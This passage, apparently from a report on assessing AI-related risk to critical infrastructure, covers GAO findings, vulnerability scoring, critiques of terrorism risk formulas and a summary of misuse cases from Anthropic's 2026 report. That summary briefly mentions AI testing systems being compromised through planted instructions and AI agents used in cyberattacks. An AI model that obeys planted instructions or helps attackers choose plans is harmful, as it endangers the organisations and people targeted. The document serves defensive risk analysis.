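| Evaluate the level of risk, from likelihood and magnitude together | 0 | 17 fell short |
| Identify mitigation measures | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Match the measures to the risks | 0 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

Most of the agencies named threats, vulnerabilities and the level of impact. Only one assessment gave a likelihood, which GAO defines as the probability that a given threat is capable of exploiting a given vulnerability. None combined likelihood with the magnitude of harm, so no agency could rank its risks. GAO saw this as one reason the agencies had trouble connecting measures to risks. One agency wrote that it had multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable but did not name them.

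The agencies blamed the short deadline and a lack of data on how their sectors used AI. CISA had not asked them in its template for likelihoods, levels of risk or links between measures and risks. It had asked about uses of AI, and the agencies found more than 150 beneficial ones.

GAO checked whether each element was present, not whether it was accurate. An agency that wrote "5%" without evidence might therefore have done better than one that explained why it could not give a figure. GAO also withheld the names of the sectors because the assessments might be sensitive, so other agencies cannot learn from its report how one agency managed to estimate likelihood.

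CISA issued a better template in August 2024, asking for specific threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, and for measures to match them. The template still did not fully cover likelihood. DHS accepted GAO's recommendation to close the remaining gaps and promised new guidance by March 2025. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, and a wider review of infrastructure policy then delayed the work. In February 2026, GAO still listed the recommendation as open, with completion expected by 31 March 2027.

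### Attacks using AI, attacks on AI, and failures of AI

DHS's guidance for these assessments divided the risks into three categories. In an attack using AI, the attacker uses it to plan, automate or enlarge an attack on infrastructure, for example by writing messages that trick hospital staff into revealing their passwords. In an attack on AI, the attacker manipulates a system that the infrastructure relies on, such as one that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first. A failure of AI can happen without an attacker. For example, the same system might rank patients badly because its makers designed it for a different kind of hospital.

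The categories help an assessor because each requires different safeguards. Staff training and better login checks protect against the deceptive messages, even in a hospital that owns no AI. To prevent manipulation, the hospital needs to control who can alter the ranking system and its data. To catch poor design, it needs to test the system on its own patients before doctors rely on the rankings. The assessor should record how confident they are in the category they chose, since the damage alone may not reveal it.

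CISA officials told GAO that they had concentrated on how each sector used AI and on the risks of those uses. This is a sensible way to find AI systems that might fail or be attacked. It works less well for attacks that use AI, because a water plant without any AI would have no uses to list, but attackers could still use AI against it.

### Expert ratings of 14 sectors

The largest recent survey of sector vulnerability, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), has a similar difficulty. In this MIT AI Risk Initiative study, 272 AI experts in 37 countries rated how vulnerable each of 14 industry sectors was to each of 24 risks from AI, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran for three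 rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

The information sector and national security were rated the most vulnerable. The information sector had median ratings of 4 to 5 for risks such as disinformation and loss of privacy, and national security had the same medians for dangerous AI capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. Finance was close behind, mainly because of fraud, security flaws in AI systems and failures of those systems. Health care had a median of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. Accommodation, agriculture and the arts received ratings of 2 to 3.

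Saeri and colleagues defined consensus on a rating as at least 90% of the experts being within one point of the median and more than 60% being exactly on it. The experts agreed most about the most and least vulnerable sectors and less about those in the middle. Their agreement is evidence of what specialists believe, but they had read one another's reasons and could all be wrong in the same direction. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI.

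The definition of vulnerability may explain some of the low ratings. When the experts rated people and organisations, "exposure" meant how much these interact with or depend on AI systems. Saeri and colleagues likewise link the low sector ratings to low use of AI. A food distributor with old software and no AI might be fairly safe from AI failures but easy for criminals to attack using AI.

A defender cannot learn from sector ratings which organisation an attacker would choose or which weakness they would exploit. The two water utilities would get the same rating. The category "weapons and cyberattacks" also covers very different attackers, from states that build autonomous weapons to individuals who misuse ordinary AI tools. On average, the experts gave this category a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, by 2030 if nobody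 took further precautions. That figure covers the whole world and every sector, and combining it with a sector's rating of 4 or 5 would not give the chance of a successful attack on a particular bank. A government could reasonably use the ratings to decide which sectors to examine first, and would then need to examine the organisations within them.

### How security teams record software flaws

Security teams use far more detailed records. Most publicly known software flaws have an identifier in a shared list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and teams use several measures to decide which flaws to fix first.

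The best known is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as medium and those from 9.0 as critical. In version 3.1, which many records still use, the basic score for a flaw that affects only the software containing it is the sum of two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × route × complexity × privileges × user involvement
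- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

The four factors in the first line are higher when an attack is easier, for instance when the attacker can work over a network and needs no account. C, I and A stand for the damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether data stay correct) and availability. Each is 0 for no damage, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. A flaw that anyone can exploit over a network without help, and that does high damage to all three, has an exploitability of 3.9 and an impact of 5.9, for a score of 9.8. If the damage to confidentiality and integrity were low and there were none to availability, the impact would fall to 2.5 and the score to 6.5. Version 4.0, published in 2023, replaced this formula with a lookup table.

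The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses data on past attacks to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days, which none of these inputs measures. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association that maintains both systems, updates the EPSS estimates daily. An estimate of 40% refers to attacks anywhere in the world, so a hospital should not read it as a 40% chance of being the victim.

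Other records list flaws that attackers have already used. In 2021, CISA started its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue and ordered federal agencies to fix the listed flaws by set dates, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. An entry is stronger evidence than a forecast, but it can appear only after somebody has noticed an attack. A flaw that one intelligence service uses rarely and in secret may be missing from the catalogue and also have a low EPSS estimate.

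### Why the hospitals might fix the lesser flaw first

Suppose the six hospitals have two flaws to fix. The first scores 9.8, has an EPSS estimate of 0.2%, and affects a single laboratory computer that is not connected to the internet. The second scores 6.5, has an EPSS estimate of 60%, and affects the public login page at all six hospitals. Attackers have already used the second flaw elsewhere, and they can automate the attack.

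The security team estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance this year that an attacker reaches the laboratory computer and uses its flaw, which would cost $5 million. For the login page, the team estimates a 1 in 50 chance at each of the six hospitals, and each attack would cost $500,000. The expected loss is $5,000 from the laboratory flaw (0.001 × $5 million) and $60,000 from the login page (6 × 0.02 × $500,000). The login page should therefore take priority, although its flaw is much less severe.

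This ranking depends on the harm entry. The laboratory flaw would move to the top if an attack through the laboratory computer could cost more than $60 million, perhaps because wrong test results would endanger patients across the region. A catastrophic-risk assessor has to look for such cases, which a team that mainly deals with everyday crime may overlook.

US policy has moved towards this approach. In June, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to prioritize flaws by four factors: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether they can automate its use, and how much control it would give them. The login page meets the first three conditions and the laboratory computer meets none of them. The order lets agencies defer fixing lower-risk flaws so that they can fix the dangerous ones sooner.

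### Weaknesses without an identifier

Many of the most important weaknesses have no CVE number. At the first organisation CISA tested, the security team failed to notice intruders who were already inside, and no software update would have compensated for that. CISA drew lessons about processes and communication from the two tests. The hospitals' failure to rehearse working offline is also an organisational weakness, and managers can find such weaknesses only by watching people work.

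In biosecurity, the target is usually a population. Its vulnerabilities include late detection of outbreaks, slow vaccine production, a shortage of hospital beds, and uneven checks by companies that make DNA to order. If cases double every five days, a health service that detects an outbreak 20 days (four doublings) earlier will face one-sixteenth as many cases when it begins to respond. Faster detection would help in the same way against a natural outbreak.

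Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply this approach to whole societies. They divide existential risk, the risk of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, into hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures. A hazard is the event that starts the harm, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets the hazard do damage, and exposure is the extent to which people and systems are in its path. They argue that researchers have concentrated on dramatic hazards and neglected vulnerabilities and exposures. In their view, a society weakened in many small ways might collapse after a fairly ordinary shock.

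The same attack can cause different harm depending on the target's vulnerabilities. If two towns lose electronic payments for a week, people may still be able to buy food in one because its shops accept cash and some residents have it at home, while nobody can buy food in the other. An assessor who looked only at the attack would miss this difference. But a vague description of a vulnerability, such as "society depends too much on technology", is no more useful than a vague threat, such as "AI could help criminals attack hospitals". It becomes actionable when it specifies, for example, that food shops cannot take cash and that the central bank or the shops could prepare for this.

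The people at risk can seldom fix societal weaknesses themselves. The experts in the MIT survey rated AI users and the affected public as the most vulnerable, but assigned most of the responsibility for prevention to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. An assessor should therefore record who could fix each societal weakness as well as who would be harmed.

### When AI changes the list of flaws

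A list of a target's software flaws starts to go out of date when someone finds another one. AI agents can now search for flaws too, and governments expect such tools to affect their own workload. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that CISA linked its June order to AI's effect on the number of flaws found and the time left to fix them.

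Suppose the hospitals can fix 40 flaws a month and learn of 30, so they keep up. If AI tools raise the number they learn of to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a month and reaches 120 after six months. Suppose also that attackers will use three of each month's 60. A team that picked 40 at random would fix two of the three on average, while a team with perfect priorities would fix all three. The extra flaws were already there before AI found them, so the discoveries do not show that the software has become worse, and attackers can no longer use the flaws that the team fixes. Discovery by AI makes the hospitals less safe only if attackers find or use the flaws faster than the hospitals can remove them.

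Faster attack development increases risk even if the number of flaws stays the same. Developers usually disclose a flaw when they release the fix, and attackers can study both. If attackers need 30 days to develop an attack and the hospitals take 21 days to install the fix, the hospitals are protected nine days before the attack is ready. If AI cuts the attackers' time to five days, the hospitals are exposed for 16 days, even though the flaw's CVSS score is unchanged.

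In an alert on 30 November 2026, CISA reported numerous incidents, without giving a number, in which attackers had used AI agents against government bodies and infrastructure organisations, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA stated that the tools had let attackers target more organisations, faster and by more routes, but had not changed which vulnerabilities they targeted. On this evidence, an assessor who already knows a target's main weaknesses should reconsider how soon attackers will reach them, but does not need to look for wholly new kinds.

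The vulnerability entry for the hospitals will therefore stay accurate longer if it describes a condition instead of individual flaws. "Public-facing software that goes unpatched for 21 days" will remain true until the team patches faster, even after it fixes the current flaw in the login page. The individual flaws belong in a dated appendix that the team updates every week.

Installing fixes faster also carries risks. Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs* reports that the Alliance, an industry group, warned in November 2026 that a change meant to improve a system can interrupt its service, and recommended careful testing and gradual introduction. The hospitals could install an urgent fix at one site first and watch it for a day before updating the other five. This would leave five login pages exposed for an extra day, but a faulty update could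 not disable all six emergency departments at once.

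## How risk formulas and detailed scenarios mislead

The hospitals' security team ranked its two software flaws by multiplying the chance of a successful attack by the harm it would cause. Terrorism analysts use a similar calculation to compare cities, ports and stadiums. The calculation assumes that the defender's choice of what to protect doesn't change the chance of an attack, which is reasonable for storms but often wrong for human attackers.

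### Threat × vulnerability × consequence

Willis, Morral and colleagues at RAND set out the formula in *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005):

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way during a given period. Vulnerability is the probability that such an attack does damage, and consequence is the expected size of the damage if it does. If a stadium has a 2% chance of an attack this year, half of such attacks would do damage, and a damaging attack would kill 200 people on average, the risk is two expected deaths this year (0.02 × 0.5 × 200).

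The formula was meant for officials who divide security money among cities. In the 2004 financial year, DHS gave 50 urban areas $675 million, reportedly by scoring each area's population, infrastructure and threat information, weighted nine, six and three respectively. Officials could use expected yearly harm to compare the risk to an airport with the risk to an electrical substation. The formula also separates three ways to reduce a risk: stopping attackers, strengthening the target and limiting the damage.

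The formula has no term for the attacker. Willis and colleagues left it out deliberately because they thought officials dividing up money needed to know which targets were in danger more than who threatened them or why. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone* reviews more than 60 articles and reports and finds that they still generally treat terrorism risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Similarly, SaferAI multiplies four factors in its models of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

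RAND acknowledged that intelligence and expert judgement support only crude estimates of threat, and that terrorists might respond to better protection in New York by attacking somewhere else. It also acknowledged that expected values can hide extreme events. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 5,000 deaths has the same expected value as five certain deaths, but only the first belongs in a catastrophic-risk assessment.

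Willis and colleagues also tested how much detail an estimate needs by comparing simple population figures with a model, built for insurers, that simulates many specific attacks. Population alone did little better than dividing the risk among cities at random, while population weighted by density came fairly close to the detailed model. The comparison favoured the detailed model, because the "true" risks in the test were variations on its own estimates. Even so, the density-weighted figure seemed good enough for dividing money over long periods. Officials who need to know what a new defence or new intelligence would change have to use the detailed model, because the density-weighted figure cannot show this.

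### When the attacker picks the target

Suppose target A is worth 100 and an attack on it succeeds 50% of the time, while target B is worth 80 and an attack on it succeeds 40% of the time. One attack will take place, and the assessor sets the threat at 50% for each target. The defender then spends its budget on A and cuts the success rate there to 20%.

| | Formula, with threat fixed at 50% each | Attacker who picks the better target |
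|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 25 + 16 = 41 | 50, at A |
| After the defence | 10 + 16 = 26 | 32, at B |

The formula understates the expected loss both times, because the average of two different losses is always less than the larger one. Here it also understates the benefit of the defence, giving 15 instead of 18. An assessor who correctly predicted an attack on A and set the threat there at 100% would overstate the benefit, expecting the loss to fall from 50 to 20, because they would miss the attacker's switch to B.

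Treating the threat as fixed also leads to a poor choice of defence. Suppose the same budget could reduce the attacker's chance of success by a total of 30 percentage points, split in any way between the two targets. By the formula, the defender should spend everything on A, where each point removed reduces the expected loss more. But if the defender takes about 23 points off A and 7 off B, the expected loss is about 26.7 whichever target is attacked. The attacker then gains nothing by switching, and the defender's expected loss is lower than the 32 that results from protecting A alone.

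These results depend on the attacker. A criminal who tries targets at random does cause an expected loss of 41 before the defence. An attacker who won't attack for an expected gain below 40 gives up once A is protected, so the loss falls to zero and the formula's 26 is too high. An assessor cannot tell which figure applies without the actor and intent entries of the threat specification, which the formula leaves out.

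### When multiplication goes wrong

The RAND formula, read strictly, is correct by the rules of probability. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack causes damage, and consequence is the expected damage if it does, so the product of the three is the expected damage. Assessors make errors when they estimate the factors separately, average them across targets, or change one without adjusting the others.

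*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) criticised methods of this kind that the US government was using to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. One objection is that the formula does not adjust for correlations among its factors. In a hypothetical group of 100 hospitals, half are well defended. Each of these has a 2% chance of being attacked this year, and 10% of attacks there succeed. At the others, which criminals see as easy targets, the figures are 18% and 90%. The average threat is 10% and the average vulnerability is 50%, so multiplying them gives an average chance of a successful attack of 5%. The correct average is 8.2%, because most attacks hit the hospitals least able to resist them. If attackers preferred the well-defended hospitals instead, the average threat and vulnerability could be the same, but the correct figure would be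 only 1.8%.

Cox also objects that risks calculated this way cannot simply be added together. RAND had noted that a successful nuclear attack on a city would change the risk to every other target within reach of the explosion. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when two neighbouring hospitals can take each other's patients. Losing either one may cause few deaths, but losing both on the same night could cause many. Adding separate estimates for each hospital would miss most of that harm.

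Cox also objects that the scores cannot show how best to divide a defence budget, and that the numbers for threat, vulnerability and consequence are subjective and ambiguous. He prefers two-level models, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses among the defences. A small example is taking about 23 points off A and 7 off B, so that the attacker gains nothing by switching.

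AI risk models can have the same faults. Touzet and colleagues found that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook how the probabilities of different events depend on one another. They argue that assessors should estimate the steps of a scenario together, following its logic, instead of collecting whatever numbers are available.

### The bioterrorism assessment

DHS built a much larger model in 2006 to rank 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. Dozens of weapons experts supplied probabilities for each step of an attack, such as choosing a target or obtaining an agent. The model arranged the steps in an event tree, a diagram in which each branch is one possible course of events, and simulations estimated the casualties at the end of each branch.

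DHS asked the National Research Council to review its bioterrorism risk assessment. The Council's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), describes mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and models far more detailed than the data could support. The reviewers also found that the model treated terrorists' decisions as random events and set their probabilities without regard to the consequences of an attack. The ability of a biological agent to kill a million people rather than ten therefore did not make the modelled terrorist more likely to choose it.

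Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), five members of the review committee, reported in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that the committee unanimously judged the model unsuitable for managing risk. Officials could not easily use it to test other scenarios or compare countermeasures. The disease simulations needed inputs that nobody had measured for any agent on the list, so their results only looked precise.

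Parnell and colleagues use the attacks of 11 September 2001 to show how such a model can understate a threat. Experts would have given a small probability to attackers choosing the World Trade Center and another small probability to their using aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these probabilities by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant.

Any one detailed plot is unlikely, but a complete tree would add its probability to those of all the other plots. Multiplying the probabilities of a plot's steps is valid, but treating the steps as independent can make the estimate far too low. If four independent steps each have a 10% chance of success, the plot has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and if it would kill 3,000 people, its expected toll is 0.3 deaths. But attackers choose each step to fit the others. If the first step has a 10% chance and each later one has an 80% chance once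 the earlier steps are in place, the plot has about a 5% chance and an expected toll of about 150 deaths.

A second National Research Council committee examined DHS's wider methods in *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). It found that, except for those for natural disasters, none of the methods were yet adequate to support decisions, because nobody had tested their validity and reliability. The committee accepted that risk depends on threat, vulnerability and consequence, but it rejected simply multiplying them to calculate terrorism risk, since the three are seldom independent. An assessor can therefore use the three factors as a checklist without multiplying their scores.

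### Attackers who do research first

In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell and colleagues (2010) defended using probabilities to assess terrorism risk. They called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator" of that risk. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the assessor knows, and that in this respect terrorists do not differ fundamentally from natural hazards or machines.

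This argument is partly right. An expert who expects attackers to move from A to B can raise the probability for B, so an event tree can allow for adaptation. But the expert would need to supply new probabilities for every defence that officials consider.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that a terrorist may know the defender's estimates and act on them. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood. An attacker might avoid the top two because the defender has prepared for them and the bottom two because they would probably fail. The third attack would then be the most likely. A less confident attacker might choose the attack that the experts rated most likely to succeed, so even a random ranking would come true.

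Vulnerability also depends on the attacker. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success reaches a chosen level. A patient attacker strikes less often than an impatient one, but a larger share of its attacks succeed, so a statement that "40% of attacks succeed" is incomplete without the attacker's time horizon.

Keeping the estimates secret would not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attack has a 30% chance of success at one port (North) and a 60% chance at another (South). A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts the toll there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts it to 200,000 at either port. The attacker cares only about succeeding. An assessor who knows only this would predict an attack on South and protect it heavily.

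The table gives the expected deaths under three assumptions about what the attacker can find out in advance, calculated from these figures.

| What the attacker can learn before choosing | South protected heavily | Both ports protected lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether the attack on South would succeed | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would succeed (choosing North if both would) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

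Heavy protection for South is best only against an uninformed attacker. An attacker who discovers that an attack on South would fail tries North, which the defender has left unprotected. When the defender cannot tell what the attacker knows, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Light protection for both ports meets that test, but if the attacker is uninformed, it leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than heavy protection for South.

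They also suggest that the defender faces the lowest risk when the attacker can research both plans, but this holds only for the risk of an attack, not of a successful one. An attacker who learns that both plans would fail stays at home, so the probability of an attack falls from 100% to 72%. The probability of a successful attack is also 72%, compared with 60% when the attacker can learn nothing.

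The table suggests that an AI model could raise expected deaths by helping an attacker work out which of two plans would fail, even if it made neither plan easier to carry out. A test of technical skill could miss this form of uplift.

Ezell objected that such toy examples do not prove that the critics' methods would work in a full terrorism assessment. One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim that the formula ranks defences correctly, but Ezell's objection remains valid against anyone who claims that the alternatives can handle thousands of targets and attackers.

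### Adversarial risk analysis

Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) offered one alternative in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*. The assessor models the attacker's decision and calculates the threat from it, rather than entering the threat as a number as in the ordinary formula. The three techniques Parnell and colleagues describe have the same general aim. Banks also served on the committee that reviewed the bioterrorism model.

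The assessor first lists the defender's options and the attacks that might follow each one. The assessor then considers what the attacker wants, what they know about the defences, and how likely they think each attack is to succeed. The assessor seldom knows these things, and so gives each a range of possible values with probabilities attached. A computer draws one set of values, finds the attack that such an attacker would prefer, and repeats this thousands of times. If 70% of the simulated attackers choose target B, the threat to B is 70%. The assessor repeats the exercise for each defence and compares the expected losses.

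For targets A and B, suppose the defender thinks there is a 70% chance that the attacker wants to do the most damage, and a 30% chance that the attacker values A as a symbol and will attack it regardless. Before A is defended, both kinds of attacker choose it, and the expected loss is 50. Afterwards, the first kind switches to B and the second still attacks A, so the expected loss is 28.4 (0.7 × 32 + 0.3 × 20). The calculation produces the fall in the threat to A, from 100% to 30%, so nobody has to enter it as an input.

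Game theory usually assumes that both sides know much about each other's aims and will reason their way to a stable outcome. Adversarial risk analysis drops these assumptions, but the assessor still has to judge how far ahead the attacker thinks. For example, an attacker who has considered switching from target A to target B might return to A if they know that the defender expects an attack on B.

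The assessor must also separate the attacker's values from the defender's. An extortion group might rank hospitals by their ability to pay, while a health ministry would rank them by the number of patients at risk. A model that assumed the group wanted to kill as many people as possible would predict an attack on the wrong hospital and overstate the harm. Assumptions about what the attacker knows matter just as much. If the group cannot see that a hospital has improved its backups, the improvement will limit the damage but will not deter the attack.

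Assuming a fully informed attacker who wants to do the most damage is still useful as a stress test. It gives the highest expected loss among the listed attacks, 50 before the defence and 32 after it. Reporting those figures as the expected loss from criminals in general overstates the risk, since many criminals are less well informed and less destructive.

### Detail makes a story seem likelier

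Every model of an attacker includes a story about what the attacker will do, and people are poor at judging how likely stories are. Adding a detail cannot make a scenario more likely. "A group attacks the hospitals through a software supplier" cannot be more likely than "a group attacks the hospitals", because every case of the first is also a case of the second.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how readily people break this rule. They described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second answer cannot be more likely, but 85% chose it.

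Critics have replied that some readers take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Another of the experiments avoids this problem and more closely resembles risk assessment. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts in two groups. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that, in 1983, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would completely suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

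The professionals thus gave the more detailed event over three times the probability of the simpler one. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the whole story easier to believe. In the same way, "an extortion group uses an AI agent to find a flaw in a supplier's software and shuts down 200 hospitals" could seem more credible than "an attack shuts down 200 hospitals". Neither group saw the other's question, so nobody could notice the contradiction. Two teams that write separate AI risk assessments are in the same position.

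Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce the error. In another of these experiments, people estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When the question asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made this mistake. An assessor could likewise ask experts to imagine 1,000 similar hospital networks and estimate how many would suffer each kind of attack in a year.

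### Missing branches go unnoticed

The opposite error affects whatever an assessor leaves out. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied this error with a diagram of reasons a car might not start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants imagined 100 times a car would not start and estimated how many each branch would explain.

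Some participants saw a version with three of the named branches missing. They should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". The last column shows how large that branch would have been if they had, based on the answers of people who saw the full diagram.

| Diagram | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 7.8% | – |
| Without starting system, ignition and mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
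| Without battery, fuel system and other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |

People allowed for only a small part of the probability of the omitted branches and spread the rest over the branches they could see. Experienced garage mechanics also failed to allow properly for the omissions, so knowing the subject did not fully prevent the error.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a cause more weight when the diagram split it into two branches. An AI assessment with six biological scenarios and one cyber scenario might therefore make biological threats look more dangerous than cyber threats only because its biologists wrote more scenarios.

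A car has a limited number of parts, and mechanics have seen most of the ways they fail. AI assessors have much less experience to draw on. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, doubt that fault trees and event trees can reveal much about catastrophic AI risk on their own, because its causes include broken components but also political, economic and social interactions, which the diagrams may not be able to represent. The car experiment suggests that readers may also not notice what a diagram leaves out.

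### Two rules for writing scenarios

The first rule is to state the probability of the broad class before describing the detailed scenario. For the six hospitals, the class might be any attack that takes the shared patient records offline for two weeks within the next twelve months. Suppose the assessor puts this at 6%. The scenario in which an extortion group with an ordinary AI account carries out such an attack through the public login page must have a lower probability, perhaps 1.2%. If the experts want to give that scenario 8%, they can see that one of their figures is wrong. The rule makes the figures consistent, although the 6% may still be mistaken.

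The two figures suit different decisions. The hospitals' $2 million rehearsals of offline work pay for themselves if the yearly chance of a successful attack is above 5%. Rehearsals help however the attackers get in, so the managers should use the 6% figure. If they used the 1.2% figure, they would reject a precaution that was worth its cost. The AI developer's account checks affect only attackers with accounts, so the developer needs the 1.2% figure. A good class of events is therefore the widest one that a single precaution would address. "Something will go wrong at a hospital" is too wide because no single precaution would address everything it covers.

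The second rule is to reserve an explicit share of the probability for scenarios that are not on the list. The hospitals' assessment might look like this, counting each attack once:

| How the attack happens | Chance within twelve months |
|---|---|
| Extortion group enters through the public login page | 1.2% |
| Extortion group enters through a software supplier | 1.4% |
| Employee sabotages the records | 1.0% |
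| Any route not listed | 2.4% |
| Total for the class | 6.0% |

Without the reserve, the listed scenarios add up to only 3.6%. The managers would compare that with the 5% threshold and cancel the rehearsals.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, call for an ample buffer for risks that nobody has foreseen. The car experiment suggests that a buffer set by intuition will be too small, so the assessor should look for a past record to base it on. One method is to check an old list of scenarios against later incidents. If last year's list covered 12 of the 20 serious attacks that followed, it missed 40%, and 40% of the 6% gives the 2.4% in the table. If AI opens up new routes of attack, a buffer based on the old record will be too small.

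If an assessor estimates the risk of a whole class directly, the reserve for unlisted routes has to come out of that total. An assessor who estimates the class at 6% and then adds 2.4% for unlisted routes has counted those routes twice and overstated the risk. But if the assessor got the total by adding up listed scenarios, it leaves out the unlisted routes, and the reserve has to be added.

All these figures look more exact than they are. Wisakanto and colleagues advise assessors to use broad bands, such as powers of ten, when they have little historical data. For the hospitals, a band from 1% to 10% would reflect the uncertainty better than 6%, but it includes values on both sides of the 5% threshold, so the managers could not use it to decide whether the rehearsals are worth $2 million. They could begin with a cheaper rehearsal at one hospital. A $200,000 rehearsal that averted a $4 million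 loss would have the same 5% threshold, but one that averted a $20 million loss would cover its cost even at 1%, the bottom of the band.

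## What observed misuse shows about attackers and targets

The hospitals' assessor worked out the 2.4% to set aside for unlisted attacks by checking an old list of scenarios against later incidents. An assessor can also use incident records to correct assumptions about who the attackers are, whom they target and how they get in. Some of the most detailed records of attacks involving AI are the threat reports that developers publish after banning users.

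### The attackers in Anthropic's 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table summarises five of its cyber cases and uses Anthropic's codes for the attackers.

| Attacker | Targets | Weaknesses | Reported harm | Basis for the identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006: suspected Russian state espionage | Over 20 organisations, mostly government, defence and drone companies in Ukraine and Europe | Staff who fell for deceptive sign-in requests; poorly protected hotel Wi-Fi suppliers | Stolen mail, drone software and over 300,000 identity records | Language, methods and targets, which match public reporting on the group Midnight Blizzard |
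| GTG-50014: suspected affiliates of the extortion collective ShinyHunters | Software suppliers, an airline, an energy company and others | Access codes left in apps and public code; flaws in web software | Data from thousands of organisations; ransom demands | Shared methods and aims |
| GTG-10007: Chinese-speaking espionage team | About 50 organisations, including government agencies | Weak or reused passwords; exposed control panels | Stolen student data and citizen records | Language, likely location, and two operators' university studies |
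| GTG-50020: Russian-speaking criminal | Hotel booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies | AI testing systems that followed planted instructions | 26 gigabytes of data from one victim; stolen access codes | Language and financial motive |
| GTG-50029: lone French-speaking activist | 42 entities, including political parties, media and think tanks | Exposed access codes; an undocumented flaw in website software | Break-ins at 14 or more; a public tool for looking up a movement's supporters | Language and political targets |

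These cases suggest a weaker link between an attacker's staff and the damage they can do. The activist worked alone and paid for no AI, running the campaign for a month on other people's access codes, but still got into a third of the targets. This person would have the lowest rating for organisational capacity in Zhang's taxonomy. Two members of the Chinese-speaking team were undergraduates studying computing, so Magic's profile of a talented computer science student seems well chosen.

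Anthropic concludes that intent now separates criminals from state-backed groups better than sophistication does. If so, a threat actor profile that rates only capacities omits intent, its most informative entry. Anthropic also judges that these campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. This estimate of uplift comes from experienced investigators, but they had no comparison group of similar attackers working without AI.

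According to Anthropic, the attacks relied on familiar methods such as stolen passwords, deceptive messages and unpatched equipment. But the activist used a flaw that nobody had documented, and the Chinese-speaking team found several such flaws in a major security product. A hospital that had fixed every publicly listed flaw could still have been exposed to both attackers.

The harms were mainly theft, extortion and loss of privacy, well short of a catastrophe. Some attacks came close to physical systems. Anthropic reports that the attackers at the energy company claimed they could control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Another affiliate broke into one software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The scenario in which an extortion group shuts down 200 hospitals through a supplier requires criminals to reach that many organisations through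 one company. This breach is evidence that they can, but not that they could shut them all down or would want to.

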